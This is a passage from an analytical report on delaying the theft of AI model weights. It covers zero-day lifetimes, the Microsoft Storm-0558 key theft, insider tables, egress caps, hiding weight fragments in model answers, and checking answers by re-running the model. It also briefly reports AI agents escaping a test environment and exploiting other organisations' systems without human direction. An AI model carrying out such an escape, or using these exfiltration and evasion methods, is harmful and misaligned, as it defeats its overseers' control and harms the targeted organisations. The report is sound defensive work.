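The best-known figures on how long zero-days last are from 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, used data on more than 200 flaws from a group that found and kept them privately. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Outsiders had found only about 5.7 percent after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

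At that rate, a state agency with ten secret flaws would have a 56 percent chance of still having all ten a year later, if outsiders find each flaw independently of the others. Installing every update promptly would do little to stop such an agency, because an update can only fix a flaw the maker knows about.

People in the trade disputed how typical the figures were. Motherboard quotes Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, as putting the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that it recorded when flaws became public. Two hostile agencies could both use a flaw for years without disclosing it, so the 5.7 percent figure does not measure the chance that a rival has found a flaw.

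The 2017 study also predates AI systems that find flaws on their own. In one month of 2026, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6 percent were real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that models anyone can download had caught up by October 2026. One system built on such a model examined a company's working code, and 94.5 percent of its reports were correct.

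Different people now often find the same flaw. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote on a security mailing list that separate groups were reporting the same problem within the few days it took to fix it. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, with duplicates every day for the first time (quoted in Willison, 2026). For Samba, a file-sharing project, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people reported perhaps a third of the valid security flaws more than once. By May, according to Tom's Hardware, the kernel's rules required people to report AI-found flaws publicly, since keeping them private no longer made sense when several researchers had the same tools.

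The yearly rate of rediscovery has not necessarily risen from 5.7 percent to a third. Bagnall's estimate covers only reported flaws, and flaws that are easy to find are more likely to be reported, and to be reported twice. The source code of the Linux kernel and Samba is also public, so thousands of people can scan it. A flaw in a private product that few people can examine may still stay secret for years. An AI company probably runs both Linux and specialised software of its own, so both quick rediscovery and long secrecy matter to it.

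Faster discovery shortens the useful life of flaws an attacker already knows, but it also makes new ones easier to find, and repairs have not kept up. Lbath and colleagues count 2.3 times as many published flaws in 2026 as in 2025, and report that severe flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often. Only 2 to 3 percent of the new records name an AI system as the finder, so the records alone cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI. The median time from a private report to a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

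If more reports arrive and each takes as long to fix, more flaws are unfixed at any moment. A supplier that receives 10 serious reports a month and needs 110 days to fix each has about 36 unfixed flaws. At 23 reports a month, it has 83. Anthropic reports a shorter average of two weeks per fix for its most serious finds, but developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported when it gave that figure, so the average may mainly reflect the easy cases. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, therefore expect developers' capacity to review and release fixes to matter more than the supply of secret flaws.

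An attacker can also look for flaws during the attack, and the search then counts as delay. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. They then found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems over days to weeks, without human direction. McQueen's formula gives an estimate of three weeks for an expert to compromise a computer with no known flaws. A defender who detects such a search in its first days has plenty of time to respond, but has almost none if the attacker searched on their own computers before the attack.

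### The stolen key at Microsoft

A stolen secret can get an attacker through layers of defence as a zero-day would, even if those layers have no flaw. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China, used both a stolen secret and a zero-day to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

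When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves to other services who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the services check the signature. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016, and could make its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let its tokens open business accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Strong passwords did not protect customers, because the tokens replaced the login.

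| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | First known access to a mailbox |
| 15 June | The US State Department notices unusual access |
| 16 June | The department contacts Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft cancels the key |
| 26 June | Microsoft works out that the group had forged its tokens |

On these dates, detection took 31 days and the response another 9, while protection was zero. Schwartau's exposure time was therefore 40 days, during which the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The exposure may have been longer, because Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and the group may have got in before 15 May. The last two dates are also hard to reconcile, since they would mean Microsoft cancelled the key two days before it understood how the group was using it.

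Nobody knows when the attack on the key itself began. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations and found no record of the theft. Its leading explanation involves an engineer's account that the same group broke into in 2021. If that is right, detection took about two years, and any barriers around the key had failed long before the group opened the first mailbox.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, because it had paid for extra logs and written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. But the alerts showed activity that could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim. Logs later showed that the group had been reading the department's email since 6 June.

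The board lists defences that at least one large cloud company already used. One is to change keys automatically and often. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it had stopped its manual key changes after an outage and had no alarm for old keys. Another is to give each customer a separate key, so that a stolen key exposes only one customer. A third is to record every token in a database when the identity system issues it, and to reject any token without a record.

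A monthly key change is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to read new email every day, but it would do much less to protect model weights. A key stolen at a random moment in the month would work for another 15 days on average, and at Schwartau's 100 megabytes per second a terabyte takes less than 3 hours to copy. The database is a better defence for weights because a forged token fails immediately, but it would not stop a thief who tricked the identity system into issuing a genuine token.

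### Insiders, who start behind the barriers

Insiders don't need to steal a password because the company has given them one. Sandia's course on physical protection, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, therefore uses a separate method for insiders that does not compare two timelines. Analysts group staff by what they can reach, what they have authority over and what they know. For each group and target, they work out the insider's best way past each layer and estimate the chance of detecting it. As with an outsider's path, they then multiply the chances of a miss at each layer and subtract the product from one to get the overall chance of detection.

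In the course's example, an insider tries to sabotage a reactor from its control room.

| Insider | Site entrance | Control room door | Sabotage itself | Combined chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Manager | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Technician | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Reactor operator | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The operator is the greatest danger, because passing the first two layers is part of the operator's ordinary working day. A company with model weights could draw up the same table for researchers, storage administrators, security staff and cleaners. It should take the threat from security staff seriously, because they made up about 41 percent of the insiders who acted against their employers in one study of commercial companies that the course cites. The instructors also warn against inventing "super-insiders"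 who know and can do everything.

The method leaves out the timeline because an insider can choose the moment, spread the steps over months and do them in almost any order. There may then be no continuous path along which to add up delays. Sandia's instructors instead assume that a non-violent insider gives up when challenged and that the guards arrive in time, so the chance of detecting the theft equals the chance of stopping it.

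Treating the combined chance of detection as the chance of stopping the theft is reasonable for uranium, which the thief still has to carry past the guards, but not for weights that leave over a network. For weights, the combined chance is only an upper limit, because it includes alarms that come after the copy has left. The method also overstates detection if the insider is one of the people who check the alarms, because the layers of detection then fail together.

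Insiders can take everything at once or a little at a time, and the course gives a real example of each. On the evening of Friday 26 January 1979, a temporary worker drove into a nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, with the night shift. The guard at the entrance mistook the worker's Florida driving licence for a staff badge. Builders had removed a gate that would have kept the car away from the building. The worker's own key opened the laboratory, and a faulty lock had left the door to the uranium area ajar. The worker took two cans containing about 145 pounds of low-enriched uranium oxide and left just before midnight, after which anyone leaving had to sign out.

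The theft took about an hour. The plant discovered it around 60 hours later, on Monday morning, when the general manager found an extortion letter and the accounting system showed two cans missing. The police arrested the worker three days after that. An analyst's diagram would have assigned a delay to the entrance, the gate and the doors, but none of them delayed the worker appreciably that night.

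The gradual thefts happened at the Chepetsk plant in Russia, where the accounting system allowed 4 percent of the material to go missing each time the staff drew up a balance. Employees stole uranium within that allowance. After security agents caught a group in 1992 with 140 kilograms, the plant took a full inventory and found 300 kilograms missing.

Stealing in small amounts is safer for the thief only if each theft is very unlikely to be detected. Suppose taking everything at once carries a 50 percent chance of detection. A thief who takes a hundredth at a time has to succeed 100 times. If each theft has a 1 percent chance of detection, independent of the others, the total chance is 63 percent, so the single theft is safer. The small thefts become safer when the chance per theft falls below about 0.7 percent. The allowance at Chepetsk brought that chance close to zero for any amount under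 the limit, so the number of thefts hardly mattered until somebody counted the uranium.

A patient employee can likewise steal weights in small pieces if the alarm sounds only when one transfer exceeds a set size. To detect this, a company has to add up what each account has copied over months, and compare accounts in case several people are working together. Defenders of weights have one advantage over the plant, because a thief who wants to run the model needs all the pieces, from the same version, whereas each can of uranium was worth something by itself. Detection is therefore timely even late in a gradual theft, provided that the company blocks the account before the last piece leaves.

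### Which defences bring back a measurable time

A defender who worries about zero-delay paths can assume that the outer layers add no delay. This applies Schwartau's rule of setting protection to zero to every layer that a password or a software flaw might open. It underestimates the delay for some attackers, who will have neither, but it gives the company a time it can justify. In the first example, that time is the 8 hours of the fifth layer, so the company has to lengthen that layer or shorten its 24-hour response.

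The table compares three ways to improve the same five layers. Each figure is the number of hours a thief needs, and the defenders win only if it is more than 24.

| Arrangement | No stolen password | One administrator's password | Two administrators' passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One password opens four layers | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Those four layers need two administrators' approval | 40 | 40 | 8 |
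| A separate administrator and password for each of the four | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| One password opens four layers, but the fifth takes 30 hours | 62 | 30 | 30 |

Two-person approval adds no delay against a thief who has both passwords, but it makes such a thief less likely. If each of 50 administrators has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt or having a password stolen, the chance that this happens with at least one of them is 4.9 percent, and the chance that it happens with at least two is about 0.12 percent. Reducing the number of administrators also helps, and RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to all its weights. With five administrators, the two chances fall to 0.5 percent and 0.001 percent.

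These figures again assume independence. One convincing fake login page can fool two colleagues, and a flaw in the approval software can let an attacker bypass both approvals. People may also approve each other's requests without reading them. Sandia's version of the rule is meant to prevent this by requiring both people to stay in full view of each other and to be equally qualified, so that each would recognise a wrong action by the other. For weights, the second person would need to see which files the first is copying and where they are going, and have the training to object.

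Separate accounts restore some measurable delay, but only for a stated number of stolen passwords. The thief in the table still needs 32 hours with one stolen password, but with two there is no margin left. The accounts also have to be separate in practice. If one administrator keeps all four passwords on the same laptop, a thief who controls that laptop again needs only 8 hours.

Buying the layers from different suppliers lowers the chance that one flaw opens them all. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any given product, they have a 5 percent chance of opening all five layers when every layer uses the same product. With five different products whose flaws are independent, that chance drops to about three in ten million, but the chance of opening at least one layer rises from 5 percent to 23 percent. Variety therefore helps when the attacker has to open every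 layer and hurts when opening any one is enough.

The Microsoft case was the harmful kind. Its services checked tokens with several different software libraries, and a service that failed to check them properly exposed the mailboxes behind it. The board concluded that cloud companies should use the same library everywhere. A cluster can follow both pieces of advice by using one well-tested way of checking identity for all the services that sit side by side, and different products for layers that sit one behind another.

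The last row of the table is the only one in which the thief needs more than 24 hours no matter how many passwords they steal, because its final barrier delays everyone equally, including people with permission. Banks do this with time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour even for a manager who knows the combination. A company could impose a 30-hour wait before anyone can start copying the complete weights, and alert several people as soon as a request to copy them arrives. An egress limit, which caps outgoing data, also slows a thief with a valid password as much as one without.

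A tester can time such a barrier in an ordinary test, without guessing who has which secret, by logging in as the most privileged user and measuring how long the copy takes. The test must also cover the custodian whose job is to move the weights, and attempts to change the delay setting. If an administrator can shorten the 30-hour wait from the same account that requests the copy, a stolen password again removes the delay.

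## Delay set by the size of the weights

However a thief gets into a cluster, they still have to get a complete copy of the weights out. If the company caps the rate at which data can leave over the network, it can set Schwartau's copying time, which is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits, which takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to copy at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 10 megabits per second.

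| File | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 gigabytes | 40 minutes | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |

McQueen's formula for software needs a guess about how fast an expert can write an exploit. This one only divides the size of the weights by the capped transfer rate, because skill doesn't make data travel faster through a capped cable. The result is right as long as the thief can't raise the cap, get around it or shrink the file. The size of the file is also uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of the most advanced models at hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the top row of the table may apply to some of them.

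The same cap slows the answers sent to the company's customers, which leave over the same connection. A cap of 10 megabits per second lets out 108 gigabytes a day. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, which needs about 93 megabits per second on average. A cap at that level would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model by one day. Much of the research on egress limits therefore concerns how low the cap can go before customers notice.

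### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt suggested a very strict version in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The company would limit the total data its servers send out over the model's life. If that total stayed below the size of the model, a thief who controlled every server could never get a full copy out over the network.

Whether a company could still do business under such a limit depends on how much text its model generates. Greenblatt argues that this amount can't be enormously larger than the size of the weights, at least for the company's best model, because a company that expected to generate vastly more text than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has one parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) for every 20 tokens of training text, so the number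 of tokens it generates could be roughly similar to its number of parameters.

Greenblatt's example assumes a future GPT-6 that fills 100 terabytes and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people.

| Space per token | Text sent out | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (no compression) | 1,600 terabytes | 16 times its size |
| 1 bit | 100 terabytes | The same size |
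| 0.1 bits | 10 terabytes | A tenth of its size |

To reach the lower rows, the company keeps the strong model on inner servers and puts copies of a weaker model inside and outside. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, and the inner servers send only the corrections. An experiment by Fabien Roger for the post, using small models, got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt doubted that this setup would get below 0.1 without further measures, so the strict version depends on a further tenfold reduction that nobody had demonstrated.

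Other choices reduce outgoing traffic further. Customers' questions don't need to be sent back out, the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside, and researchers who use the model heavily can work in a building next to the servers, on a network with its own limit.

Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that the proposal could cheaply ensure that nobody gets the weights out without defeating the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads and compressing text would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt claimed no expertise in security and had not asked experts to review the post. The main uncertainty was how much text a model generates relative to its number of parameters, which is known to AI companies but not to outsiders. Cheap, heavily used models are harder to protect this way because they generate far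 more text for their size.

In a note later added to the top of the Alignment Forum copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because OpenAI had begun to favour smaller models that do more computing for each answer. He changed his mind only partly, since much of those models' computing goes to reasoning that users do not need to receive. A reviewer on the LessWrong copy replied that the effect would not last and expected models to grow again from 2026. If they do, the delay from any given upload cap will grow too.

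Greenblatt's design caps uploads with a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly. A stolen password could not raise this cap, and it would hold even if all the monitoring failed. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a hardware cap in their draft SL5 standard for the same reason. In Greenblatt's design, splitters on the cable would also feed several independent devices that count the outgoing data, some built from different hardware in case one supplier had planted a backdoor.

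### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary" controls, already in use, on data leaving the systems that hold the weights. They are among more than 100 new security controls, most of which follow established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called these more experimental. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual.

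Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed, even after compromising much of its network. It described this as a future goal, so the limits of May 2025 were presumably not yet that low. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. That would set the permitted outflow in the formula to zero, and a thief would have to physically carry the weights out.

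The announcement gave neither the cap nor the size of the weights, so an outsider could not calculate the delay. Anthropic did report that setting any limit required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its detection and response.

Anthropic did not design the protections to stop states that target it specifically, or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. These attackers are the most likely to get past the other controls, so a copying delay would matter most against them.

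Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an appendix on the security of model weights. A commenter on Rinberg's post quotes its phrase "multi-terabyte model weights", which gives a rough idea of their size. The commenter also quotes Elon Musk's figures for xAI's models, 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. At one byte per parameter, Grok 4's weights would take about 28 days to transfer out at 10 megabits per second. The commenter doesn't say whether xAI has a cap.

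### How long a hidden theft would take

A thief who fills the whole cable blocks the company's customers, and somebody will soon investigate. A patient thief would take less and hide it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long that would take. Their thief already controls the servers and can read the weights but can't carry anything out of the building. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief sets up fake customer accounts and conceals pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The time in days is

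T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction of that size that remains after the thief compresses it, E the data each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of an answer that can carry stolen data. If the company has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

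| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 terabytes | Assumed, for a model like GPT-4 |
| Remaining fraction | 1/32 | Assumed, as an extreme case |
| Text per user per day | 240,000 bits, about 10 pages | Rough estimate |
| Thief's accounts | 200,000 | Guess: 0.2 percent of 100 million users before anyone would notice |
| Usable share of an answer | 0.1 | Published work on text, also assumed for images, sound and video |
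| Daily chance of detection | 0.1 percent | Guess |

With text answers, the thief gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. Stealing the full model then takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and stealing the compressed one takes 187.5 days. The chance of success is 0.999^6000, about 0.2 percent, for the full model, and 0.999^187.5, or 83 percent, for the compressed one.

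The results change greatly if users also receive pictures or sound. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, the inputs give:

| What an average user receives per day | Full model | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

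Brown and colleagues summarise their finding as a cut in the delay from months to days, which matches the second row. For text alone, compression cuts the delay from years to months. A company that serves text and video from the same protected servers loses almost all of the delay, so Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the systems that make images and speech from those that hold the main model.

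Little of the 6,000 days comes from the cap itself. With 100 million users, the company sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, and a thief who could use all of that would have the full model in 1.2 days. The rest comes from the thief's wish to stay hidden, so it depends on the guesses about accounts and usable share. Doubling the number of accounts would halve every time in the table.

The daily chance of detection matters just as much. At 0.1 percent, a theft would go unnoticed for 1,000 days on average. In the breach records that Farhang and Grossklags studied, the average time to discovery was about 198 days. With that average, the thief's chance of finishing the 188-day theft undetected would be about 39 percent instead of 83. To stop such a theft 95 percent of the time, a company would need a daily chance of detection of about 1.6 percent. To stop the 3.7-day theft as reliably, it would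 need 56 percent.

Like Lohn's model, this one leaves out the time needed to respond. If responding takes 2 days, the critical detection point in the 3.7-day theft comes after 1.7 days. The model also keeps the daily chance of detection the same however fast the thief works, although Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity should be easier to notice.

The 1/32 figure has the weakest support. Brown and colleagues fully tested compression on only two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They shrank the smaller one to about a fourteenth of its size, and its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The larger one, at about a tenth of its size, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though they used far less computing to restore it. Random guessing scores 25 percent. Other measurements suggest that big models may lose less than small ones,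 but the team lacked the computing power to run the full tests on a model with 70 billion parameters. These results don't show how well a stolen model with 1.8 trillion parameters would work at 1/32 of its original size. A cautious defender would still plan for a smaller file than the one on disk, because companies commonly run models at half or a quarter of their original size.

Brown and colleagues tried three measures against the theft of weights. Extra training made a model 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add at most about 19 days to the 188. Continually rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together, looked more promising, but they found ways to undo much of it. The third measure adds no delay. It hides a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The mark took 0.1 seconds to compute and survived further training,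 so a company that found a stolen copy could tell which server it came from. They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

### Checking answers against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can reduce the share of each answer that carries stolen data by checking whether the model would have written that answer.

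A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same question again with the same seed should give the same answer. Small rounding differences between computers change a few tokens, but about 98 percent of tokens have only one plausible value. The company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate server with a trusted copy of the model re-runs a random sample. A thief who alters answers to carry data will produce tokens that the trusted copy would not, which raises an alarm. The thief can avoid the alarm only by hiding data in the few places where more than one token is plausible.

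Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that could pass through those places. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it was less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would slow theft by a factor of at least 200. For a 1-terabyte model that produces 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, the time to steal the weights rises from about 1 day to more than 200. The limit applies to any method of hiding data in the text, including ones nobody has invented yet, while a detector that looks for known tricks gives no such limit.

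If we replace 10 percent with 0.5 percent in Brown and colleagues' formula, the 188-day theft takes 3,750 days and the thief's chance of success falls from 83 percent to about 2 percent. These figures are rough because the two teams measure the share of an answer differently. The checks also cover only text, so images would need a separate method.

Checking answers takes a moderate amount of computing. Re-running a finished answer is several times faster than writing it, since the server can process all the tokens at once, and it only needs to check a sample. False alarms could be a bigger burden. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 0.01 in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean five false flags per answer, and the second would mean one in every 20 answers. Staff could look into each flag at the lower rate, but at the higher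 rate the company would have to add up flags over many answers and act only on patterns.

The whole 200-fold slowdown disappears if a thief who controls the main servers can also control the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate, mostly disconnected machines, or with an older version of the code from before the break-in. They also assume that the thief can't alter the log, predict which answers the server will check, or signal in some other way, such as through the timing of messages. They tested four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters with ordinary generation, but not with a speed-up technique that many companies use. Someone has apparently tried the scheme in practice, since they thank a colleague for lessons from implementing it in real settings.

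### Making room for a tighter cap

The other approach is for the company to shrink its own traffic, so that it can lower the cap without hurting customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested Greenblatt's idea of using a smaller model to compress answers. On real conversations between people and chatbots, a general small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Small models trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9%, with no loss. When the researchers first asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the figure fell to about 3% on mathematics and coding problems.

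Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem, between 0.0006 and 0.004 of the size of a full answer. A small model attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model answers them, and the small model tries again. The large model can derive the questions itself, so only the ten answers leave the protected servers.

The table converts these ratios into delays for a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of text a day, with the cap set exactly at the compressed traffic. The last two columns show the delays if the thief can also shrink the weights.

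| Compression of the company's text | Daily cap | Full-size weights | A quarter of the size | 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 6 hours | 45 minutes |
| General small model (0.18) | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 1.4 days | 4.2 hours |
| Specialised small models (0.09) | 90 GB | 11 days | 2.8 days | 8.3 hours |
| Brief rewriting (0.03) | 30 GB | 33 days | 8.3 days | 25 hours |
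| Ten questions (0.004) | 4 GB | 250 days | 63 days | 7.8 days |

In his post about the results, Rinberg gives more cautious figures for the full-size weights: 5 to 10 days for the two lossless methods, up to 20 for rewriting and 250 for the questions. As the columns show, compression helps both sides. If a company compresses its traffic to 0.09 of its original size, the theft takes 11 times as long, but a thief who compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts that time by a factor of 32. The last column may be too pessimistic, since a 1-terabyte file may already be a compressed version of the model, and compressing it further would then save the thief less time.

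The 250-day delay is not achievable yet. With the ten questions, the small model recovered between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. Much of that gain came from the small model rethinking its work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, the large model's answers made the results slightly worse. Rinberg says that the method isn't ready for production. A company could use ordinary compression whenever the questions fail, but the cap would then have to allow for that.

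Real caps also need some slack above average traffic, because traffic varies over the day and a cap set at the average would block customers every afternoon. Suppose average traffic is 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 1.5. A thief who uses only the slack can take 0.5 terabytes a day without crowding out customers, and needs 20 days to steal a 10-terabyte model. Using the entire cap would cut that to 6.7 days, but every customer would lose service in the meantime, and the operator would very likely notice.

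A cap on outgoing data has to apply to the total from all servers and data centres. Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If ten data centres share the traffic and each has a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief inside one of them needs 10 days to take a 1-terabyte model. A thief inside all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in a day. The commenter on Rinberg's post estimates that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that models are 1 to 10 terabytes in size. Without compression, stealing the weights could therefore take anywhere from a few hours to 10 days, and only the companies know where they fall in that range.

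### What a cap does not slow down

The limit doesn't apply to anything that leaves by another route. A person can carry terabytes out on a drive in the time it takes to walk out of the building. Greenblatt proposes a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups and watch each other. These measures would make theft harder, but any delay would come from guards, doors and cabinets, as in the physical timeline, rather than from the size of the file.

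The cap does little to delay the theft of small secrets. Some organisations run a public model with a small private add-on that adapts it to their work. Rinberg calculates that a 100-megabyte add-on would leave in 2.4 hours if the organisation's normal traffic was 1 gigabyte a day. RAND notes that the ideas behind a model can leak through conversations or a visible screen, where no cap applies. An encryption key is typically only 32 bytes. If the company keeps an encrypted backup of the weights on a less protected system, a thief can copy the backup at full speed and then needs only the key. The cap therefore needs to cover every system that holds a copy, encrypted or not.

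A rival can also train a new model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The cap has to let those answers out because the company sells them. A billion tokens of uncompressed text is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send under a cap of 10 megabits per second. Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform much worse than the original, so the rival gets less, but the size of the original doesn't delay the copying at all. Greenblatt considered a different version, in which an intruder uses the company's own chips to train a small copy that is easier to smuggle out. That would occupy many chips for a long time, and Greenblatt thought it would be very hard to do unnoticed.

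Finally, an intruder may not need to take the weights out. Someone who controls the servers can run the model there without its safeguards and send out only the results. Greenblatt thought this considerably less harmful than a full theft, since the company can end it by regaining control, but he thought it could still cause huge problems. Even a tight egress limit allows a great deal of use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its platforms for human feedback, where the filters against biological weapons did not run between May 2025 and April 2026. This use was authorized and involved no theft. At 2 kilobytes an answer, the 133 million exchanges come to about 270 gigabytes, or less than 1 gigabyte a day, which would not trigger any egress limit.

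To catch misuse of that kind, a company has to monitor what the model is doing, and this monitoring is incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is' reading of Anthropic's latest report, monitoring after the fact still does not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. Misuse inside the cluster may therefore go undetected for a very long time, and since the harm begins with the model's first answer, the size of the weights does not give the company more time to respond.

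## A worked timeline for one cluster

To give a cluster one rating, its owner has to score network thefts and physical thefts from the building on the same scale, then take the lowest score. The example below does this for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips that holds the only copy of a 10-terabyte model. Staff and a few customers use the model, and their text traffic fits within a connection that hardware caps at 10 megabits per second. Every value in the table is an assumption, even where a source suggested it.

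| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 10 terabytes | Invented |
| Cap on outgoing data | 10 megabits per second | Invented |
| Chance per day of noticing a network theft | 1 percent | Invented; breach records suggest about 0.5 percent |
| Chance of detection at fence, door, inner wall and cage | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | The earlier drive-theft example |
| Guards' response time | 320 seconds | The same example |
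| Chance that the exit search finds a hidden drive | 0.3 | Sandia's value for "low" |
| Chance that a second person notices an illicit copy | 0.7 | Sandia's value for an escort |
| Power use | 150 megawatts | Invented |

The two insider figures come from an exercise in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. Its instructors convert verbal ratings into probabilities, from 0.1 for very low to 0.9 for very high, and give a dedicated escort a 0.7 chance of detecting an insider. The example also assumes that defenders who act in time always succeed, and that hackers who try to switch off sensors always manage it.

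### Four paths and their scores

On the network path, a thief already controls the servers and sends the weights out through the capped connection. At this size and cap, the theft takes about 93 days. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, Brown and colleagues' formula gives a probability of interruption of about 0.61. At half the cap, the theft would take 185 days and the probability would rise to 0.84, so halving the rate helps the thief only if it cuts the daily chance of detection by more than half.

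A thief who can shrink the file to 1/32 of its size needs only 2.9 days, and the probability of interruption falls to about 0.03. Increasing the daily chance of detection to 10 percent raises it only to about 0.26. Reaching 0.9 would take a daily chance of about 55 percent, so staff would more often than not notice the theft on its first day. The faster theft is also worth more to the thief. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model may have lost its value by the time a thief has spent months or years taking it, but a model stolen in three days is still new.

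Outsiders who break in and take the drives have a 0.975 probability of being interrupted, as in the earlier example. If they first hack into the building's network and disable the fence and door sensors, that probability falls to 0.5, because only the inner wall's sensor can then raise an alarm in time. The cage's sensor still works, but guards responding to it would arrive 20 seconds too late.

The fourth path is theft by a custodian whose job includes copying the weights. The copy takes just under three hours at an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, and it fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Nothing looks wrong until the exit search, so the probability of interruption is 0.3. Requiring a second person to watch the whole copy raises that probability to 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.79, unless the two are working together, in which case it stays at 0.3.

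The 0.3 may be too high for a patient custodian. Sandia's instructors warn that insiders can test a system with what look like ordinary mistakes. A custodian could leave an empty drive in a bag several times to learn how carefully the guards search.

| Path | Full-size file | File shrunk to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
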